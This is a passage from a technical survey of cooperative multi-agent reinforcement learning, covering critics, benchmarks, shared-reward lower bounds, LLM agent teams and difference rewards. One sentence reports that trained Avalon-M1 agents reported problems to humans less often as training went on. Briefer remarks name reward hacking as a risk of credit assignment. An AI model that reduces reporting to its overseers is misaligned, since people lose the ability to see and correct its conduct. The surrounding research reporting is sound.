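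Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a Dec-POMDP. The puzzle is to decide whether a given set of tile types can cover a large grid so that neighboring tiles always fit. The environment gives each agent a random grid position, one bit at a time, and each agent then names a tile for its position. The team loses a point if the positions are the same but the tiles differ, or if the positions are adjacent and the tiles don't fit. Because neither agent knows the other's position, they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. If the grid is 1,024 squares wide, the environment needs just 40 steps to hand out the positions, but each agent's policy must specify a tile for more than a million squares. A controller that saw both positions would only have to find two tiles that fit.

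This is a worst-case result, and some special cases are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem is NP-complete if the agents don't affect each other's movements or observations and their pooled observations reveal the state. If the agents also have a single common goal state and every action costs the same, a polynomial-time algorithm exists. Even a rope connecting the two robots can remove their independence, because one robot's move may pull the other. Goldman and Zilberstein also cite a proof that even approximating the best joint policy remains in the hardest class. Practical learning methods therefore look for good policies without guaranteeing that they are close to the best.

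### Training together and acting apart

Agents that must act separately can still train together, an approach called centralized training with decentralized execution. One common way to use the extra information available during training is a central critic. Another is value decomposition, which writes the joint value as a combination of functions, one for each agent.

A critic predicts the return, and the algorithm subtracts this prediction from the return the agents actually receive. The difference estimates the advantage of the chosen action. The algorithm makes that action more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative.

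Suppose a warehouse robot can't observe whether a shift is busy or quiet. The two are equally common, and a busy shift adds 10 to the team's reward whatever the robot does. Action A adds 1 to the reward, action B adds nothing, and the robot currently chooses each action half the time. A local critic, which receives only the robot's observations, predicts a reward of 5.5. A central critic that also receives the type of shift predicts 10.5 for a busy shift and 0.5 for a quiet one.

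| Shift and action | Reward | Advantage, local critic | Advantage, central critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, A | 11 | +5.5 | +0.5 |
| Busy, B | 10 | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| Quiet, A | 1 | −4.5 | +0.5 |
| Quiet, B | 0 | −5.5 | −0.5 |

On average, A has an advantage of 0.5 with either critic. The robot needs many samples to average out the noise with the local critic, whereas every sample moves the policy in the right direction with the central critic.

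This benefit depends on how the algorithm uses the critic. Some algorithms use the critic's value for an action directly, instead of comparing an observed reward with a prediction. In the same example, a trained local critic would always give 6 for A and 5 for B, while a central critic would give 11 or 1 for A depending on the shift, so the noise would come from the central critic. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that central and local critics that take histories as input lead to the same policy update on average, but that updates from central critics have higher variance.

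The values learned by local critics, by contrast, become outdated when teammates change their behavior. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore describes the choice as a trade-off between bias in the critic's values and variance in the policy updates, and suggests that neither kind of critic will be better in all environments.

A critic given only the true state can even be wrong on average. Suppose a robot can read a sign before it reaches a fork. If it reads the sign, it takes the correct path and earns 1. Otherwise it guesses and earns 1/2 on average. The state at the fork includes where the goal is, but not whether the robot read the sign. If the robot reads the sign half the time, the critic predicts 3/4 at the fork whether or not it did, so reading the sign appears to have no value. A critic given both the state and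 the history avoids this error. According to *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, this type has the highest variance in theory but often performs well, because its values are easier to learn.

Neither kind of critic changes the information an agent has when it acts. In the two-bit game, a central critic can receive both bits during training, but the best policies the agents can learn still score 3/4.

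### Independent and multi-agent PPO on StarCraft

The standard way to measure what a central critic contributes is to compare two versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a policy can change in one update. For each sampled action, PPO maximizes

$$\min\left(\rho_i\hat A,\;\text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right),\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_i\mid h_i)},$$

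where $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage. With $\epsilon=0.2$, PPO gains nothing by making a good action more than 20% more likely than before. In independent PPO (IPPO), the critic sees only the agent's own observation. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), it also sees global information. Both train on the shared reward.

Early comparisons used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit with a limited view and the team fights the game's built-in opponent. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) found IPPO far ahead on some hard maps. A few months later, *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) found hardly any difference. The table shows median win rates in percent, with dashes where the 2020 comparison has no figure.

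| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 |
| 6h vs 8z | 60 | 9 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| 27m vs 30m | – | – | 69.5 | 93.8 |

On corridor, MAPPO never won in one implementation and always won in another, although both had a central critic, so implementation mattered much more there than the choice of critic. The critic's input is one likely factor. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave the critic the full state and suspected that the size of this input or irrelevant details in it were harmful. The version of MAPPO in the table's last column gives the critic both global information and information about the particular agent, without duplicates. With the duplicates included, its win rate on 3s5z vs 3s6z was only 63.3%, though results on this map varied widely between runs.

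In the 2021 comparison, IPPO and MAPPO were less than four percentage points apart on 22 of 23 maps. The exception was 27m vs 30m, in which 27 marines fight 30. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also found that IPPO performed poorly on all six maps they tested when they removed clipping from both the policy and the critic. They suggest that clipping protects agents from some of the instability that their teammates' learning causes.

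In the card game Hanabi, the central critic helped more in larger teams. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 points out of 25, and MAPPO, which uses the central critic, averaged 23.89. With five players, IPPO averaged 20.75 and MAPPO 23.04. Results for three and four players were in between.

"Independent" is a slight exaggeration for these StarCraft results, because the agents in both studies shared network parameters. Even IPPO's training was therefore centralized to some extent.

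### Newer benchmarks

StarCraft tests a team against an opponent. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, presented at the AAMAS conference, instead tested 11 algorithms on tasks without opponents. They include MAPPO and MAA2C, another actor-critic method with a central critic, as well as the value-decomposition method QMIX. Some of the average scores over five runs are:

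| Task | MAA2C | MAPPO | QMIX | Highest of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 7 agents on a 30×30 grid | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 agents | 6.87 | 17.10 | 0.00 | 27.85 |
| Cooperative Pong, from images | −0.33 | 13.22 | 199.57 | 200.00 |
| Overcooked, Asymmetric Advantages | 487.80 | 0.30 | 300.00 | 487.80 |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

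No algorithm was best on every task, and none found a useful policy for Coordination Ring. MAA2C and MAPPO both have central critics, but one scored 487.80 and the other 0.30 on the same kitchen layout. Papadopoulos and colleagues used default or published settings without extensive tuning, which may partly explain such gaps. The actor-critic methods trained faster in most tasks. Training on foraging took about one hour with MAA2C, two with MAPPO and eight with QMIX. The benchmark doesn't include IPPO, so we can't use it to isolate the effect of the central critic.

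*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of PPO, MAPPO and IPPO, tuned for each scenario and without shared parameters. The median difference favored MAPPO in 29 of 32 scenarios, but it was often small. One exception was two-player Hanabi, where IPPO led by 1.3 points. *CoRe-MARL* (2026) reports results on an applied problem, redistribution among centers in a network, where the final reward was −5.68 for MAPPO and −17.81 for IPPO. MAPPO also gave the worst-served center 31% more service.

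These comparisons show a modest advantage for central critics in most tasks, but many of the tasks may not test the hardest part of a Dec-POMDP. Tessera and colleagues also trained each agent with and without memory. Memory significantly improved the results in only 16 of 37 scenarios, so in most of them an agent could do about as well by reacting only to its latest observation. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) likewise found modern benchmarks in which policies without memory match or beat those with it. Of three simple navigation and communication tasks, Tessera and colleagues found that memory helped most in the one where only the speaker sees the goal, only the listener can move, and the listener has to learn the goal through a narrow message channel.

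*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* reports a much larger advantage for the central critic, but the result isn't reliable. On simple_spread, where three agents have to cover three landmarks, it gives an average reward of 1.92 for MAPPO and −23.19 for IPPO. The task's own reward subtracts distances and collision penalties, so it can never be above zero. The positive score must come from the bonuses the study added for covering and approaching landmarks. But MAPPO covered only 0.27 of the three landmarks on average and IPPO covered 0.96, so MAPPO should have received the smaller landmark bonus. The study doesn't give the size of the bonus for approaching landmarks, so the actual task reward can't be worked out. On the same task, Tessera and colleagues found a median difference of less than one point.

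### Testing a trained team

An average score can hide starting positions from which the team regularly fails. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a quick way to look for them. Their method, DisQ, uses the fact that agents with a shared reward are all predicting the same return. If their predictions differ widely, they may be expecting different things to happen. DisQ measures the total disagreement

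$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\left|\max_{a_i}Q_i(o_i,a_i)-\max_{a_j}Q_j(o_j,a_j)\right|$$

and selects tests as follows:

1. Run 25 episodes and set a threshold that 90% of their starting states stay below.
2. Generate a new starting state, either at random or with a genetic algorithm that changes the agents' positions to find low rewards.
3. Calculate $D$ for this state, which takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation.
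4. Run the episode only if $D$ is above the threshold.

Gross and colleagues tested teams trained with deep Q-learning on four tasks: covering landmarks, the speaker-listener task, collecting coins and defending a grid against zombies. They trained each team once with a separate network per agent and once with a single shared network. An episode counted as a failure if its reward was among the lowest 5% in random testing. The speaker-listener team with separate networks gave these results:

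| Test method | Episodes run | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| Random with DisQ | 4,310 | 491 | 11.4% |
| Genetic | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Genetic with DisQ | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

DisQ found more failures per episode in most tasks, but random testing with DisQ had a failure rate of only 3.4% when three agents with a shared network had to cover landmarks. DisQ made no difference in the zombie game, because the starting positions hardly affect the final reward. It also misses disagreements that develop later. When two agents with separate networks had to cover landmarks, 22% of failures involved a large disagreement at the start, and another 60% involved one only during the episode. DisQ needs well-trained agents with their own action values, so it doesn't work for MAPPO.

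Agents can also reasonably disagree when they see different things. In the two-bit game, suppose both agents always output 0. An agent that sees a 0 correctly expects a score of 1, and one that sees a 1 correctly expects 1/2. So when the bits are 1 and 0, the agents disagree even though the team scores, and when both bits are 1, they agree even though the team fails. DisQ would therefore select the wrong cases.

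A low reward doesn't prove that coordination failed. Gross and colleagues measured how often two agents with separate networks collided when they had to cover landmarks. Collisions occurred in 48% of failed episodes and 22% of the others.

To find the cause, a designer can replay a failed episode with different actions. If even a controller with all the observations can't do better, the starting state is hard. If one agent could have saved the episode alone, its policy may be at fault. If several agents would have had to change their actions together, the problem is more likely coordination. But the designer also has to check the new actions in every other situation that looks the same to the agents. When both private bits are 1, agent 1 could save the round by outputting 1 instead of 0. But if it output 1 whenever it saw a 1, the team would fail when agent 1 saw a 1 and agent 2 saw a 0,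 and the average would still be 3/4.

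## How much experience a shared reward needs as the team grows

A larger team has more choices to get right, but a shared reward gives it only one number per step to learn from. *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng, 2005) proves a lower bound on the number of trials, or complete runs of the task, that a team needs if it receives only the team reward.

### One right action per agent

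The proof uses a problem with one state and one step. Each of $n$ agents chooses between two actions. One action is right for that agent and gives a local reward of 1, and the other gives 0. The right actions are independent of each other, so knowing agent 1's right action doesn't help in guessing agent 2's. The team reward is the average of the local rewards, which is the share of agents that chose correctly.

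If each agent sees its local reward, one trial is enough. An agent that receives 1 keeps its action, and an agent that receives 0 switches.

If the agents see only the average, they can test one agent at a time. They all play action 1 first and note the reward. In each later trial, one agent plays action 2 while the others stay at action 1. If the reward rises by $1/n$, action 2 is right for that agent, and if it falls by $1/n$, action 1 is right. This takes $n+1$ trials. (The team can skip the last one, because the first reward already shows how many agents started with the right action.)

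Testing groups of agents can be faster. Suppose there are five agents, and let $x_i$ be 1 if action 1 is right for agent $i$ and 0 otherwise. The first trial, with everyone playing action 1, gives the sum of all five. In the next three trials, agents 1, 2 and 4 switch together, then agents 1, 3 and 4, then agents 2, 3 and 4. The change in reward shows how many agents in each group had the right action before switching:

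$$s_1=x_1+x_2+x_4,\qquad s_2=x_1+x_3+x_4,\qquad s_3=x_2+x_3+x_4.$$

The sum $s_1+s_2+s_3$ is $2(x_1+x_2+x_3)+3x_4$, which is odd exactly when $x_4=1$. With $x_4$ known, $x_1=(s_1+s_2-s_3-x_4)/2$, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ follow in the same way. The first trial then gives $x_5$. The team therefore finds all five right actions in four trials instead of six.

### The counting proof

Bagnell and Ng's theorem limits how much any such scheme can save. For any learning algorithm that sees only the team reward, and any $\epsilon$ below 0.05, there is a version of this problem in which the algorithm needs at least

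$$m\ge\frac{0.32\,n+\ln(1/4)}{\ln(n+1)}$$

trials to come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value. Coming within 0.05 means that 95% of the agents choose correctly. The proof has four steps:

1. The team reward can take only $n+1$ values: $0, 1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$.
2. After $m$ trials, there are at most $(n+1)^m$ possible sequences of rewards. The final policy of a deterministic algorithm depends only on this sequence, so the algorithm can produce at most $(n+1)^m$ different policies.
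3. Now choose each agent's right action by a fair coin flip. Any fixed policy is then right for about half the agents. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, the probability that the policy scores at least $1-2\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-0.32n}$.
4. The probability that any of the algorithm's possible policies scores this well is therefore at most $(n+1)^m e^{-0.32n}$. If $m$ is below the bound, this is less than 1/4. The algorithm then fails on most versions of the problem, so there is at least one on which it fails.

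For example, ten agents have $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible combinations of right actions, but two trials can produce only $11^2=121$ different reward sequences, so no algorithm can tell all the combinations apart after two trials, however it chooses what to try.

Bagnell and Ng extend the bound to the expected performance of randomized algorithms, since running a randomized algorithm amounts to picking a deterministic one at random. The proof also covers a central algorithm that sees and controls every agent's action, so the bound holds even with full information and unrestricted communication.

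### What the bound means for particular teams

The table compares the bound with the number of trials needed to test agents one at a time. The middle column is for the stricter goal of finding every right action, for which the counting argument requires $(n+1)^m\ge 2^n$.

| Agents | Bagnell and Ng's lower bound | Minimum to find every right action | One agent at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | less than 1 | 3 | 10 |
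| 1,000 | about 46 | 101 | 1,001 |
| 100,000 | about 2,780 | 6,021 | 100,001 |

Bagnell and Ng illustrate their theorem with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial per day, and write that learning from the team reward may take on the order of 100,000 days (274 years). That figure fits the method of testing one light at a time. Their formula divides by the logarithm of the team size, so it guarantees only that learning takes at least about 2,780 days, which is more than seven years.

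For a team of nine, the bound is less than one trial, so it rules out nothing. A small team can therefore succeed with a shared reward without contradicting the theorem.

### Local rewards and logarithmic growth

Bagnell and Ng also prove that a team with local rewards can learn a near-optimal policy from a number of trials that grows only as $\log n$. This result covers problems with many states and steps, under four conditions:

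- Each agent has its own state, and its next state depends only on its own action and the current states of at most $B$ agents, including itself.
- The designer knows which agents affect which, but not the transition probabilities or rewards.
- The agents have an exploration policy that makes every combination of an agent's action and its neighbors' states occur with at least a certain probability in each trial, whatever the team size.
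- After exploring, the designer estimates all the probabilities and local rewards and finds the best policy for this estimated model offline.

The logarithm comes from protecting every agent against bad luck. Suppose that in the one-step problem, the right action gives 1 with probability 0.8 and the wrong one gives 1 with probability 0.2. Each agent tries both actions $c$ times and keeps the one with the higher average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given agent chooses wrongly with probability at most $e^{-0.36c}$. To keep the probability of any mistake in the whole team below 5%, it is enough that

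$$n e^{-0.36c}\le 0.05,\qquad\text{or}\qquad c\ge\frac{\ln(20n)}{0.36}.$$

A team of 400 agents needs 50 trials, enough for each agent to try each action 25 times. A team of 100,000 agents needs 82 trials. All the agents explore at the same time, so the larger team needs more trials only because it has more agents that might be unlucky.

Over many steps, small errors in the estimates could add up across the team. Bagnell and Ng bound this error using the radius of influence $r(T)$, the largest number of agents that a change in one agent's state can reach in $T$ steps. The objective is an average over agents, so such a change alters it by at most $T\,r(T)/n$. The total error from all $n$ agents' estimates therefore doesn't grow with $n$. The radius grows in proportion to $T$ on a line of agents and to $T^2$ on a grid.

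Bagnell and Ng call the exploration condition fairly strong. On a grid where each light has four neighbors, $B$ is 5. If each light starts in one of four equally likely states and picks one of two actions at random, the probability of seeing a particular combination of five states and one action at the first step is $\tfrac12\times(\tfrac14)^5$, or 1 in 2,048. The team may therefore need many thousands of trials, although the number of trials hardly changes between 100 and 100,000 lights. They add that random actions always explore well enough to keep the growth logarithmic, but that the number of trials then depends much more heavily on $B$ and $T$.

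The theorem covers only the number of trials, and finding the best policy for the estimated model may still take a lot of computation. It also doesn't show that agents do well if each maximizes its own local reward, because the designer uses the local rewards as data and chooses a policy that maximizes their average.

### Bagnell and Ng's simulations

Bagnell and Ng tested the one-step problem with the noisy rewards described above, using 400 agents according to the text but 200 according to the title above the learning curves. A learner that estimated each agent's rewards from local rewards did better than one that estimated them from the team reward by least squares. With 400 agents, one agent's choice changes the total reward by 0.6 on average, while noise in the other 399 rewards gives the total a standard deviation of 8. A gradient method that used the team reward did significantly worse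 than both learners.

They also tested a version of Guestrin and colleagues' computer-rebooting problem, with the machines arranged in a ring. The agents learned with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. In the plotted runs, with 10 and 20 machines, the agents learned much faster from local rewards. Learning speed with the team reward matched earlier findings that the number of samples needed grows roughly linearly with team size. With local rewards, the agents needed about the same number of samples at every team size, up to more than 100 agents. However, REINFORCE with only local rewards isn't guaranteed to find the best policy for the team.

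### Language-model teams with one reward

A shared reward has nevertheless worked well in practice. For example, the StarCraft teams trained with independent and multi-agent PPO used an undivided team reward. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach with teams of language models.

An Avalon-M1 team has a lead agent, called the CEO, and up to eight specialists that the CEO can hire. They share files and a message board. All of them use the same 120-billion-parameter model, and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done so far. Training works as follows:

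1. The model makes 16 attempts at the same task, each with a team of up to nine agents or with a single agent.
2. For each attempt, the algorithm adds up the rewards that all the agents received before the time limit.
3. It calculates one advantage per attempt by comparing this total with those of the other attempts.
4. It uses this advantage to update the model on everything that every agent in the attempt wrote.

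The algorithm never estimates what an individual agent contributed. Additional penalties apply to failed tool calls and to hiring fewer specialists than the task allows. The time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, makes it worthwhile for agents to work in parallel.

Zarov and colleagues trained the model in 147 environments, in fields such as software engineering, finance and scientific research. Its average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after 200 training steps. The average combines results under four limits on the number of specialists, one of which is zero, so part of the gain may come from agents that work better individually.

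Zarov and colleagues also compared the trained model working as a team of up to eight specialists with the same model working as a single agent. The team scored higher on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and 3.6 percentage points higher on average. But a team also writes much more text. On 11 of the benchmarks where the team did better, they also tested a single agent that had to produce as much output, and it recovered about four fifths of the pooled gain. The team's clearer advantage was speed, since it needed only about a third of the single agent's estimated time.

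These results show that a team can learn from one undivided reward. Zarov and colleagues didn't train a version with individual credit, so the results don't show whether a shared reward works as well. They also didn't train a single agent with the same amount of computation. They note that their method needed large batches and may not scale to hundreds of agents. The batches grew from 200 to 900 groups of attempts, or from 3,200 to 14,400 attempts per update.

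In two of three tests of human oversight, the agents reported problems to humans less often as training progressed, although they still refused harmful actions. Zarov and colleagues suggest the decline may have occurred because training didn't reward outside reporting, but their experiments don't isolate the cause.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team, describes a different approach, in which only the lead agent, the orchestrator, learns. The orchestrator creates subagents and gives them parts of the task. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the algorithm treats their answers as observations from the environment. The Kimi Team chose this approach to avoid ambiguous credit assignment and the instability of training all the agents together.

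The orchestrator also receives rewards for creating subagents and for the subtasks they finish. These rewards shrink to zero during training. On searches for many separate items, the resulting team scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent. *Kimi K2.5* doesn't compare this team with one whose subagents also learn.

*WideSeek-R1* (2026) trains the lead agent and subagents together and gives them all the same advantage, on the grounds that more complex credit assignment may lead to reward hacking. It averages the updates over the agents in each attempt so that attempts with many subagents don't dominate training.

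In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly compared several ways of training a team of research agents, using the same starting model and data each time. All agents shared one model. In the last version, a judge labeled each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. Helpful reports then received no blame when the team failed, and harmful ones received no credit when it succeeded.

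| Reinforcement learning | Accuracy on BrowseComp | Steps on the longest path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.50% | 403 |
| Lead agent only | 70.39% | 422 |
| All agents, same team credit | 71.00% | 323 |
| All agents, credit adjusted for each report | 73.49% | 244 |

BrowseComp is a set of difficult web-search questions. The longest path is the number of steps that agents had to take one after another, so a shorter path means less waiting. Training with the same credit for all agents shortened the longest path but slightly reduced accuracy, while training with adjusted credit shortened the path and increased accuracy.

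The differences in accuracy are small, and with 1,266 questions in the benchmark, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The judge also receives the correct answer and the evidence each subagent found, so the last version learns from more information than the team reward contains. Wu and colleagues used only four attempts per question, compared with 16 in Avalon-M1, which may have made undivided credit less effective.

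### Do shared weights explain the difference?

In Bagnell and Ng's problem, the team has to learn a separate fact about each agent. But the agents in Avalon-M1 share one set of weights, so training on one agent's experience can improve all of them. This could explain why a shared reward works better in practice than the theorem suggests.

A short calculation shows when shared weights help. Suppose all agents in the noise-free one-step problem currently choose at random. Let $z_i$ be $+1$ if agent $i$ plays action 1 and $-1$ if it plays action 2. Let $h_i$ be $+1$ if action 1 is right for that agent and $-1$ if action 2 is. The number of correct choices then differs from its average, $n/2$, by $\frac12\sum_j h_jz_j$. A simple policy-gradient method multiplies this difference by $z_i$ to get agent $i$'s update:

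$$\frac{z_i}{2}\sum_j h_jz_j=\frac{h_i}{2}+\frac12\sum_{j\ne i}h_jz_iz_j.$$

The first term always points toward the agent's right action. The second term is noise from the other agents' choices, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{n-1}/2$. With separate weights, the noise therefore grows with the team while the signal stays the same size.

If the agents share weights and receive the same input, they learn from the sum of their individual updates. When the same action is right for every agent, this sum has an average of $n/2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n(n-1)/2}$, so the signal grows about as fast as the noise. But if action 1 is right for half the agents and action 2 for the other half, their signals cancel and the sum averages zero.

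The table shows how many trials the agents must average over, without changing their policies, to reduce the noise to a third of the signal.

| | 10 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | 81 | 8,991 |
| Shared weights, same right action for everyone | 17 | 18 |
| Shared weights, right actions split evenly | no signal | no signal |

In the evenly split case, more training can't help, because agents with the same weights and the same input can't follow different policies. Adding each agent's number to its input would let the network choose different actions for different agents, but the network would then have to learn $n$ unrelated facts. The lower bound would apply again, because it covers every algorithm that sees only the team reward.

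Shared weights therefore help only if the problem has fewer unknowns than agents. Suppose 100,000 traffic lights belong to ten known types, and all lights of the same type have the same right action. The team can find the right actions in 11 trials by switching one type at a time. A network could take advantage of this if it receives each light's type as input, but if it receives only an arbitrary number for each light, it would also have to discover the types.

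The theorem's bound is below one trial for nine agents, so Avalon-M1's success is consistent with it even without considering shared weights. (Each agent makes many decisions per attempt, so the number of unknowns isn't simply nine, but a single language model learning from one final reward also makes many decisions.) The agents' tasks probably have much in common, since searching carefully, reporting clearly and checking results are useful in most roles, and the model can adapt to the role described in its instructions. Avalon-M1 also starts from a model that can already do many of these tasks, whereas the agents in the theorem start with no knowledge of which actions are right.

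Shared weights aren't enough to make undivided credit work well. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, all the agents used one model, and accuracy still fell slightly. Measuring the effect of sharing would require training the same team on the same reward with and without shared weights. Existing language-model systems differ in both respects. According to *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows* (2026), MAPoRL trains a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each agent, and M-GRPO uses different models for the leader and the subagents.

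Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested teams in which each agent had its own adapter. The agents answered the same math problem, a router picked one answer, and the team received a reward if that answer was correct. One group of agents learned from this shared reward, and another from an estimate of each agent's contribution. The noise in the contribution-based updates was 41% of that in the shared-reward updates with three agents, 15% with six and 9% with nine.

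In teams of three, training agents on their estimated contributions instead of the shared reward made no clear difference. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward and by about 3.4 with contribution estimates, but results varied too much between runs to tell which method was better. In teams of nine, agents trained on their estimated contributions did better in 24 of 30 paired comparisons. They were also less likely to get worse when updates were larger. At twice the learning rate that worked best for the shared reward, 4 of 10 agents trained on the shared reward ended more than five points below their untrained accuracy, while none of those trained on estimated contributions did.

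A small team can learn from a shared reward without shared weights, but the noise already matters with nine agents. However, this test was unusually hard for the shared reward because the router picked one of the nine answers at random. Eight times out of nine, an agent's reward depended entirely on another agent's answer.

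## Estimating each agent's contribution to a shared reward

When agents train together and the environment provides only one team reward per step, the training algorithm can estimate how much each agent contributed and use that estimate as the agent's learning signal, instead of giving every agent the full reward. Some methods compare the team's result with what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. Others learn one value function per agent and combine these functions to predict the team's return.

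### Difference rewards

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the first approach in the 1990s, in work that includes *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. The difference reward of agent $i$ is

$$D_i(s,\mathbf a)=r(s,\mathbf a)-r(s,(a_{-i},c_i)),$$

where $c_i$ is a default action, such as doing nothing. The subtracted term doesn't contain $a_i$, so for any two actions $a_i$ and $a_i'$,

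$$D_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})-D_i(s,a_i',a_{-i})=r(s,a_i,a_{-i})-r(s,a_i',a_{-i}).$$

The agent's best action, given what the others do, is therefore the same under $D_i$ as under the shared reward. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, call a reward with this property factored. The shared reward is factored too, but it contains noise from the other agents' actions. If the shared reward is the sum of the agents' contributions, the subtraction in $D_i$ removes this noise completely.

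Calculating $D_i$ requires the reward the team would have received under a joint action that didn't occur. The algorithm therefore needs either a formula for the reward or a simulator that can return to state $s$, and it must evaluate the reward one extra time per agent. Because difference rewards use this additional information, they don't contradict Bagnell and Ng's lower bound for learning from an undivided reward. In the one-step problem that the bound is based on, 100 agents can learn from a single real trial, but only with 100 additional evaluations of the team reward.

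Tumer and Wolpert also describe the Aristocrat utility, which subtracts the average reward over the agent's possible actions instead of the reward for one default action. They tested both on a problem in which each agent decides whether to include one faulty measuring device, and the goal is for the errors of the included devices to cancel out. With 100 agents and 200 steps per run, agents with the team reward struggled to learn, while those with the Aristocrat utility did best. With 1,000 agents, their result was up to twenty times better than that of a simple greedy search.

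Difference rewards can be zero when agents' contributions overlap. Suppose a team earns 10 if at least two of three agents push, and the default action is not to push. If all three push, removing any one of them leaves two, so every difference reward is $10-10=0$. If only two push, removing either leaves one, so each of those two gets $10-0=10$. The difference rewards add up to 0 in the first case and 20 in the second, although the team earns 10 in both.

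Each agent's zero is correct, since the team would lose nothing if only that agent stopped. But if all three agents are indifferent, they may all stop at once. An agent that pushes alone also gets 0, so it learns nothing about the value of having a partner. If difference rewards stay near zero while the team reward is high, the agents' work is probably redundant. If the team reward also stays near zero, the task may need several agents to act together. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) mentions D++ for such tasks, which adds imaginary copies of an agent and measures how the team's score changes. One copy of the lone pusher would raise the reward from 0 to 10.

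Another limitation is that the proof above covers only one step. Over several steps, an agent's earlier actions can change $s$, and therefore the term that the algorithm subtracts. Suppose a firefighter can put out a small fire immediately, which prevents 1 unit of damage, or wait until the next step, when the fire has grown and putting it out prevents 5. The firefighter's difference rewards add up to 1 in the first case and 5 in the second, even though waiting causes 1 unit of damage that the team could have avoided.

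One-step difference rewards can still work well in practice. In Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator, eight hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft fight a fire that spreads randomly across a 64-by-64 grid. After each step, the simulator replays it with the same random numbers but without one agent's water or firebreak, and that agent's reward is the amount of burning it prevented. The burn score, which measures how long the cells burned on average, fell from 26.6% with a shared reward to 20.9% with difference rewards. The learning algorithm was MAPPO in both cases, and difference rewards did better in all eight pairs of runs with the same random seed.

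### The counterfactual baseline of COMA

Many environments can't be reset to an earlier state. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, therefore replace the extra simulations with a learned central critic. Their method, COMA, calculates agent $i$'s advantage as

$$A_i(s,\mathbf a)=Q(s,\mathbf a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid h_i)\,Q(s,(a_{-i},a_i')).$$

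The sum is the counterfactual baseline, which is the predicted return if agent $i$ redrew its action from its own policy while the other agents kept their actions. This baseline has the same form as the average in the Aristocrat utility, so the designer doesn't need to choose a default action. Because $Q$ predicts the long-run return, the advantage also includes the action's later effects, such as the damage from letting a fire grow.

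The critic takes the state and the other agents' actions as input and has one output for each of agent $i$'s actions, so the number of outputs doesn't grow as agents are added.

In the pushing example, suppose each agent pushes with probability 0.5. If exactly two push, each of them has an advantage of $10-(0.5\times10+0.5\times0)=5$. If all three push, every advantage is 0, so COMA has the same problem with redundancy as difference rewards. But if only one pushes, each idle agent has an advantage of $0-0.5\times10=-5$, because the team would have earned the reward if that agent had pushed too. The difference reward for an idle agent is always 0.

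The baseline doesn't change the policy update on average. For any baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action,

$$\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\,b=b\,\nabla\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

With an exact critic, COMA therefore has the same expected update as a method that subtracts nothing or subtracts the value of the state, and the methods differ only in how noisy their updates are.

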